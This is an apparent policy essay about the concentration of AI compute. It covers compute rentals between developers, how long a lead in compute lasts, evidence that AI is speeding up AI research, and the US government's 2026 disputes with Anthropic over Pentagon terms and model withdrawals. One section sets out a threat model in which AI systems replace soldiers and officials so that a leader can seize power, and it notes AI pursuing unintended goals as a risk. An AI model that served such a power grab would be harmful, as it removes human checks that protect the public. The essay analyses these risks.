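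The gap in compute between companies and public institutions was already wide in 2023. That year, Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, that the largest university model had used 1 per cent of the compute of the largest industry model. They also compared Britain's plan to spend £100 million on public compute with Amazon's plan to invest $35 billion in data centres in Virginia alone. The public share of the largest AI supercomputers had been falling since 2019 and has fallen further since 2023. Universities also lose researchers to industry. Korinek and Vipra report that 73 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 21 per cent in 2004, and that companies use access to compute to recruit them.

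How much this matters depends on what an outsider wants to do:

- To build a comparable model, a university needs a training cluster that it cannot afford.
- To test a finished model, it needs far less. It can pay for access through the developer's service, or run an open-weight model on a few dozen chips. The obstacle may be the terms of service, which can define what research the company permits and when it may suspend an account.
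- To audit a developer, a regulator needs training data, internal test results and access to unreleased models. A public supercomputer would not provide any of these. The regulator needs the company's consent or a legal power to demand them.

A lack of compute explains why public institutions cannot build frontier models, but it only partly explains why they cannot check them. Falling prices and open-weight models make testing easier but do not give auditors more information. Marciniak's article reviews other research and does not measure how often a lack of compute has stopped a study.

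Public money does not always reduce this dependence. Vipra and Myers West noted that the original plan for the National AI Research Resource, a US scheme to give researchers compute, would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the large cloud companies. Marciniak adds that free cloud credits may steer universities towards topics that suit the provider's products. A laboratory that tests a company's models on compute donated by that company has a reason to be careful about what it publishes.

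Government agencies that use AI can depend on a single cloud company more than they appear to. An agency may buy models from three developers so that it can replace any of them, but all three may run on the same cloud.

### From profits to political influence

The economist Luigi Zingales, in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), describes how economic and political power can reinforce each other. A company with market power earns high profits and spends some of them on influencing the rules. Favourable rules protect its market position, which helps it earn more. He named this the Medici vicious circle, after the Florentine banking family.

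The owner of a large compute stock would benefit from many such rules, including those on mergers, electricity connections and liability for harm its models do. Vipra and Myers West expected companies that control scarce compute to defend their position by any available means, including policy advocacy. The OECD warns that dominant companies active in several parts of the AI industry could unduly influence regulation. Neither source gives an example of an AI company profiting from a rule it obtained this way.

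Total spending on lobbying or elections would not prove that the loop works either. Companies lobby more when a government threatens them, so high spending can be a sign of weakness. AI companies also want different things from regulation, and their efforts may partly cancel out. A researcher would have to show that the spending changed a rule and that the change protected the company's profits. The loop also needs large profits to start, so in 2024, when developers were selling at close to cost, the owners of chips and clouds were better placed to start it.

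A company can influence a government by threatening to build elsewhere, even if it never donates or lobbies. Marciniak observes that a few very large electricity buyers can affect how a region plans its grid while remaining free to choose another region. Some authorities have resisted this pressure. Ohio introduced special tariffs that make data centres bear more of the risk of new power infrastructure, and Ireland adopted a new policy for connecting data centres to its grid.

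### When leaders need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove an old check on power, the need for many people's cooperation. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to process them and engineers to keep the systems running. Any of these people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer of them, and the systems might obey whoever controlled them.

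Every AI worker needs chips to run on. If one copy of a model takes 50 chips, a company with a million H100s could run 20,000 copies at once, and each copy could handle several tasks. In discussing misuse, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one person with AI could do what once took a team of experts and a great deal of money. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI could perform any mental task a human can, a concentrated market would give the companies in control unprecedented power, well beyond the economy.

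The argument applies to heads of government at least as much as to executives. A president already commands an army, a police force and a civil service, and would need AI only to replace the members who might disobey, whereas an executive would first have to acquire that kind of authority. Moving compute from companies to a government could therefore increase this danger.

No one has yet seized power in this way, and the argument depends on several assumptions. The systems would have to be good enough to replace soldiers and officials, including those who do physical work. They would also have to obey, but Grey and Segerie treat AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend as a separate, serious risk. Opponents would probably have their own AI too.

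A company's power also depends on whether it owns its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic control their models but rent nearly all their compute. If the head of either company tried to use its models to seize power, the cloud providers could cut off its access to the chips. Google, Meta and SpaceX own both their models and most of the chips that run them, so no outside provider could cut them off in this way.

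### Does competition between owners protect the renter?

In May 2026 Anthropic, which already rented computing capacity from several companies, agreed to rent from a direct competitor, SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models. The first agreement gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). This addition equalled roughly a fifth of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 and allowed the company to raise its customers' usage limits.

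Under an expanded deal, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The two businesses had become close. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while it rented some of that site's capacity to Anthropic.

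SpaceX had little reason to refuse to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor, because it gave up little by doing so. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg's report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. Renting it out brought in far more than leaving it partly idle.

The arrangement has since grown to two agreements. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either company can still leave on 90 days' notice, but neither can give that notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk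 Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

SpaceX now depends heavily on Anthropic and Google, which provide more than half its revenue by renting its compute (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Anthropic pays more than Google, so it must account for over a quarter of SpaceX's revenue. Musk has sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine, and has warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips.

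Anthropic depends less on SpaceX than SpaceX does on Anthropic. Their contract is worth at most $84.5 billion, out of at least $518 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on AI infrastructure over ten years, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议*, which cites Reuters. SpaceX's share is about 16 per cent, and the rest goes to companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would reduce SpaceX's share to about 11 per cent. By Hirschman's test, a permanent break would probably hurt SpaceX more.

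A sudden break could hurt Anthropic more. What matters over a few months is

shortfall = compute the departing owner supplied − spare compute that others can supply before the notice runs out

If an owner that supplies 20 per cent of a developer's compute withdraws it, and other suppliers can replace only 5 per cent within 90 days, the developer loses 15 per cent of its capacity. It must then limit its customers' use or postpone training. Installing new chips takes an estimated three to six months, so the developer can replace the compute within 90 days only if another supplier has unrented chips already running. Musk wrote of the original agreement, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," and an owner that asks for a short lease may well want the machines back.

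Long contracts should make supply more secure, but they also oblige the renter to pay for compute it may not need. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If demand for its models fell, Anthropic would have to ask for easier terms from its suppliers, some of which sell competing models.

Competition between compute owners protects a large developer fairly well if any one of them refuses to supply it. It gives much less protection in a general shortage, when every owner has a reason to serve its own models first, and none if a government orders all the owners to stop supplying the developer.

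Smaller renters have even less protection. According to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026), Reflection AI, a smaller developer, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. That is about a twentieth of what Anthropic will pay at full delivery, so SpaceX could lose Reflection without losing much revenue. Most universities and public agencies rent far less than Reflection does, and a cloud owner could raise their prices or stop serving them and lose almost no revenue.

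## Does a lead in compute last?

A company or country with more compute than its rivals may not keep the advantage for long. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, so rivals can later do what only the leader can do today. But the leader can also use its chips to run AI systems that do AI research, which may help it pull further ahead. How much either effect matters depends on what the leader wants the compute for.

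### How long a follower needs

When algorithmic efficiency improves, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. The gains come from better model designs, training methods and data. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower. Each year the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g, and the follower's stock grows by a factor h. The follower reaches the leader's present capability after t years, when

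(g × h)ᵗ = k, so t = ln k ÷ ln(g × h)

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, better algorithms triple the effective compute of each chip every year (g = 3), and the follower's stock of chips doubles every year (h = 2). The follower would then reach the leader's current level in ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.3 years. It would take 2.1 years with better algorithms alone and 3.3 years with new chips alone.

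The value of 3 for g is an assumption. To measure g, researchers must know how much compute went into each model, and Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. The follower would need 1.7 years if g were 2 and one year if g were 5.

The formula also assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to building models. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, according to Epoch AI. A follower with few customers can put a larger share of its chips into research and catch up sooner.

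Reaching the leader's present level does not close the gap, because the leader uses better algorithms too and also buys more chips. If the leader's stock grows by a factor H each year, then

leader's compute ÷ follower's compute after t years = k × (H ÷ h)ᵗ

Efficiency gains don't change the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's, because they help both equally. If both stocks grow at the same rate, a leader with ten times as much compute stays ten times ahead. If the leader's stock quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the follower's triples, the gap grows from tenfold to about 24-fold in three years.

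The same quantities give the follower's lag, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now:

lag = ln k ÷ ln(g × H)

With a tenfold gap, g = 3 and H = 4, the lag is about 11 months. After three years of the faster growth just described, the lag grows to 15 months.

No leader can outgrow everyone else indefinitely. Investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the top developers use most of the world's computing power, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if this investment more than doubled every year. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

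A leader also has to keep buying. An owner with a quarter of the world's compute that bought nothing while the total tripled, as it did in 2025, would end the year with a twelfth. (Lenders who accept chips as collateral face the same ageing.)

### How far behind are the followers?

The best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about as well in cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The lag may be longer or shorter in other fields. With g at 3 and H at 4, a lag of six or seven months corresponds to a roughly fourfold gap in compute.

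The real gap is probably wider for some of these developers. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together, including the open-weight developer DeepSeek, owned little more than half as much compute as OpenAI alone used. So followers are probably benefiting from more than their own chips and ideas. For example, they can read what the leaders publish and train on answers from the leaders' models.

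Comparisons of released models also understate the lead, because developers keep stronger models for internal use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this point essential for judging the pace of progress.

Among the largest developers, more compute has not reliably produced a better model. Google owns the most compute, but its best models were six months behind on coding in August 2026, according to Albergotti's *Google doesn't need the LLM crown* (2026). That month, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

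Google caught up with OpenAI within weeks, when its Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an index of model intelligence, level with GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's previous large model had scored 30, and a newer, cheaper model had scored 41. Google could recover after falling behind because it had so many chips, but a university or a small company could not count on doing the same.

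Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. By October 2026 its Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Anthropic had rented much more compute by then, but it could afford to because its models were already selling. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic got the extra compute because it had a good model, although that compute may now help it stay ahead.

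### How compute could make a lead grow

AI models can write research code, run experiments and monitor training runs. If they help build a better model, that model can do more of the research on its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. It uses chips both to run the models that do the research and to test their ideas.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out a simple model of the process:

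capability = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an algorithmic improvement that has the same effect as adding chips. Suppose growth in chips and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress. To double the overall pace without faster growth in chips, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, since (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

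Finding these improvements takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally,

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

A laboratory needs four to nine times as much labour to double or triple its pace of research with the same compute for experiments. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic would now need about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

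Under the same formula, automation could make a compute lead more valuable. If two laboratories have equally large human staffs but one has ten times as much compute for experiments, the one with more compute improves its algorithms √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If AI did all the labour, that laboratory could also run ten times as many AI researchers, and it would progress √(10 × 10), or ten, times as fast.

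This is a limiting case, since people still do much of the work. It also leaves out that new ideas get harder to find, which slows the leader first. A follower can still use the easier ideas the leader has already found, if it can learn what they are.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

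METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other ways of analysing them give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

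METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

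By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.) Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI had more compute than before, which by itself allows more experiments. OpenAI warned that its overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures.

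OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish tasks without help. In October they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for inference (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, 2026). If people still have to do the hardest parts of a project, speeding up the rest saves only some of the time.

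In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

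A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's new head, gave recursive self-improvement as a reason for Gemini's recovery, according to DeepTech深科技. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true. If new ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep its usual pace, and AI could supply the extra effort without visibly speeding up progress. An executive's remark is still much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

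Faster progress may have causes other than AI research assistants. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research. METR's data is more recent and includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that public models alone could suggest a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

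On this evidence, AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, though how much is still very uncertain. The evidence doesn't show that the largest owner of compute benefits most. Google's parent company had several times as many chips as Anthropic used, but its AI lab, DeepMind, found no acceleration.

### Can followers get the same speed-up?

A follower can rent the leader's released models and use them for its own research. If everyone could afford the same number of equally good AI researchers, progress would be faster, but the leader's advantage would not grow.

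In practice, the leader has its newest models months before anyone else and can afford to use them far more. According to OpenAI's November figures, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. That is about $600,000 per researcher over a 250-day working year, or $600 million for a laboratory with 1,000 such researchers, though a laboratory that runs its own models pays less than list price.

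Secrecy also affects whether a lead lasts, because followers benefit from more efficient algorithms only if they learn the methods or find them independently. Anthropic told METR that it redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Suppose the leader's secret methods multiply its algorithmic efficiency by nine each year, while the follower's efficiency triples. Even if both add chips at the same rate, a tenfold gap in effective compute grows to thirtyfold after one year and ninetyfold after two.

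A lag of constant length becomes more serious when progress speeds up. If the leading models improve twice as fast, open-weight models could remain six or seven months behind while the gap in capability doubles.

Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may never catch up if frontier models continue to need enormous amounts of compute and can also improve themselves rapidly. Both conditions would have to hold, and even rapid self-improvement would leave followers a chance if its methods leaked or if it soon met diminishing returns.

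A leader may also have to slow down for safety reasons. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra, and the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by another 59 per cent in a week. But OpenAI reported in September that researchers offset about 85 per cent of this drop by moving work to other models. Restricting one model may therefore give followers some time without leaving much of the leader's compute idle.

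### Which uses of power need the best model?

Developers need the best model, or one close to it, to win customers with very hard problems and to speed up their own research. An army or intelligence service may need such a model to break into systems that an opponent defends with AI. In these cases, even a few months' lead can be valuable. The advantage goes first to the developer, which may not own the chips it uses. Only a few companies can compete for this advantage, and none holds it for long while they keep overtaking one another. But if one starts to improve much faster and keeps its methods secret, it could hold the advantage alone.

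Many other uses need only a model that is good enough. A tax office that wants to check every return has little reason to pay for the best model if an older one makes few mistakes. Albergotti argues that companies now compete on whether AI does a job and what it costs, so Google could do well without leading on quality. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 to Astra's 53 but cost less than a quarter as much per task.

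For work of this kind, a lead in compute can last even after a lead in quality has gone. When models need less compute to run, every owner can run more copies, but an owner with ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many. Followers can reduce that advantage only by adding chips faster than the leader does. This favours Google, Microsoft and Amazon over developers that rent chips.

According to Segal, middle powers hope that using AI throughout their economies will matter as much as inventing it. This hope is reasonable for public services and most businesses, but a country that uses AI everywhere still needs a great deal of compute.

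Once a model can read messages well enough, mass surveillance also depends on the amount of computing power available. The same would be true of a leader's attempt to replace disobedient officials with AI. A government somewhat behind the frontier could try either if it controlled enough chips, and each gain in efficiency would reduce the number it needed.

Some dangerous uses of AI don't require the best model or many chips. If an open-weight model can help someone break into a hospital's network, one copy running on a few dozen chips may be enough. Leading developers can delay this by keeping their newest models private, but they cannot prevent others from building equally capable models later. As algorithms become more efficient, more people can do this kind of harm, even if a few companies own most of the world's compute.

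## Can a government command the companies that hold compute?

Some writers think that large technology companies have begun to act like states. The political analyst Ian Bremmer wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that they "exercise a form of sovereignty" over a digital space he considered beyond regulators' reach. Segal, who quotes him, adds that frontier AI developers understand their models better than officials do, so a sudden advance could catch a government unprepared. Developers could also set safety standards before any legislature acts, or cut off a weaker state's access to compute during a dispute. They also have more money to spend. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

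Every company that holds compute is subject to some state's law. Its staff can go to prison, a court can freeze its bank accounts, and the police can enter the data centres that house its chips.

A government may want to stop a company from doing something, such as releasing a model, or to make it do something it has refused to do. Stopping a company is usually easier. In 2026 the US government tried both with Anthropic and had much more success at stopping it.

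### How the Pentagon tried to change Anthropic's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

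According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address.

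On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or the Pentagon's affiliates. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

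Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with it. Within a week the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies had begun to comply. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the announcements, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

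| Measure | Legal power | Effect | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | None cited | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | District court blocked it, 27 August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | None cited | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | District court blocked it, 27 August |
| First designation, 3 March | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 defence procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | District court set it aside, 27 August |
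| Second designation, 3 March | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 25 September |

### How both rulings can stand

The district court in San Francisco and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed different measures under different laws. Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared attacks on military computers through a globalised supply chain. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model the military was already running.

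The 2018 law is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three appeals judges read it as covering the risk that any person, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product's design or operation so that it fails to work. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever, so a future Claude might refuse to do something the military needs.

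Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that Congress sends challenges under the 2018 law straight to the D.C. Circuit. Lin therefore had no power to decide that part of the dispute. The appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower law. The government can obey both courts by keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain while letting other agencies use it and letting contractors do unrelated business with Anthropic.

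The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment. The appeals majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Lin also held that the Constitution required a hearing before the government acted, while the majority held that the urgency justified hearing Anthropic afterwards.

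There is evidence for both views of the motive. Hegseth had ordered on 9 January that every Pentagon AI contract must allow any lawful use, so he did not invent the term to punish one critic. But Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memo on 2 March calling Anthropic a hostile party, and two days later he emailed its chief executive about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

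Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought that because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", the word meant deceptive and subversive acts, which would not include openly enforcing a contract. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases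 since 2018. The designation remains in force while the request is pending.

### Who depended on whom

The Pentagon contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was worth at most $100 million a year, and by the end of March the company's annualised revenue was $30 billion:

$100 million ÷ $30 billion ≈ 0.3 per cent

Anthropic puts its total loss in the billions of dollars, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Most of that must come from other customers whom the label scared off or forced to stop using Claude. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the quarter when the dispute began. By Hirschman's test, the government could not do enough damage just by taking its own business elsewhere.

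Hegseth's order to contractors was much more dangerous. Amazon and Google own most of the chips that Anthropic uses, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the order would have forced them to choose between the US military and Anthropic. If they had chosen the military, Anthropic would have lost most of its compute. The 2010 law lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of certain sensitive systems, but Lin found nothing in it that lets the Secretary decide who else his contractors do business with.

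The military also depended on Anthropic. Segal points out that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran while the Pentagon was labelling the company a risk. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. In April the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software.

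Anthropic could do little with this dependence. Its two restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not see how the military used Claude or switch off a copy already in use. Its power over the Pentagon came from its ability to withhold the next version. The Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon evidently thought it could replace Claude, though doing so would take months.

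Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon did not get the clause it wanted and stopped buying Claude. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can force an AI company to supply a model on terms the company has rejected.

### How the government took two models off the market

The government's control over releases began with a programme that it described as voluntary. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April had alarmed officials. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

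1. The NSA tests a model's hacking ability using classified methods and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Under section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in this process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Both the May draft and the final order ruled out such a requirement.

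Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

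The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It replied that the technique exposed only a few minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Officials had earlier asked the company to hold back the models and it had declined, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. This suggests that officials wanted more time, rather than a fix for one fault.

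The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that a particular activity now needs an export licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually name particular buyers, whereas this order covered every foreigner in the world.

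Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to its announcement (quoted in Willison 2026). The models had been unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic had obeyed at once while objecting in public, although it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's measures. A lawsuit might not have helped in time, since the D.C. Circuit took 28 days just to refuse Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the designation in the Pentagon dispute (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A government can therefore make a company comply for a few weeks even with an order that a court would later strike down.

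### Does the United States now license frontier models?

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models became unavailable. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this was "at the request of the US government" and that OpenAI had planned to open it to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

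The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events as licensing in all but name, since a company now shows its model to officials, waits, and releases it when they agree. The think tank is on the left, but some writers on the right had already reached the same view. When Trump signed the order, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation argued that it would amount to involuntary licensing. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), he cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

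The argument doesn't require the executive order itself to have any legal force. The order provides a way of asking, and export controls provide a threat. Let D be what a developer loses by delaying a release, C what it would lose if the government forced a withdrawal, and p the chance that a refusal would lead to one. The developer should agree to the delay if

D < p × C

If a two-week delay costs $100 million and a forced withdrawal would cost $1 billion, the developer should agree to the delay whenever it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is above 10 per cent. Before 12 June a developer could reasonably have put that chance close to zero, but the order against Anthropic raised it for every company.

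The administration's answer is section 3(c) of the order and its general position that AI should not be regulated. A defender could add that OpenAI agreed to the request, that export controls long predate this dispute, and that the government lifted the controls in this case within three weeks. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. Two cases in one month are also weak evidence of a permanent system.

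Still, the critics seem to be right about how things worked in June. If developers were free to decide, one could have released a powerful model against the government's wishes without consequences, but Anthropic did so and soon lost two models. The system does lack much of what people expect from licensing, such as published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The government reportedly finished the framework for covered models in early August but did not publish it. According to The Information, it was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders cannot tell whether later models needed approval.

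The order does not define a "trusted partner", and there is no limit on how long partners may have a model to themselves. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives its own party early access before an election and denies it to the other. Because these decisions would be secret, neither Congress nor the courts could easily check them, so this power would belong to the president and a few officials.

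The largest developers might gain as well. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written before the June withdrawal, argues that a system of private deals suits companies that already have access to the White House, because they help write the rules and can keep newcomers from becoming partners. The law firm A&O Shearman was soon advising companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. If the framework develops this way, the government and the leading firms could both become more powerful, at the expense of smaller developers and the public. Anthropic's experience suggests that the companies would still have less power than the government, because it can withdraw its favour quickly.

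Anthropic and many of its critics agree that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. Anthropic wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Two bills introduced in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, address parts of the problem.

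### How the European Union and China compare

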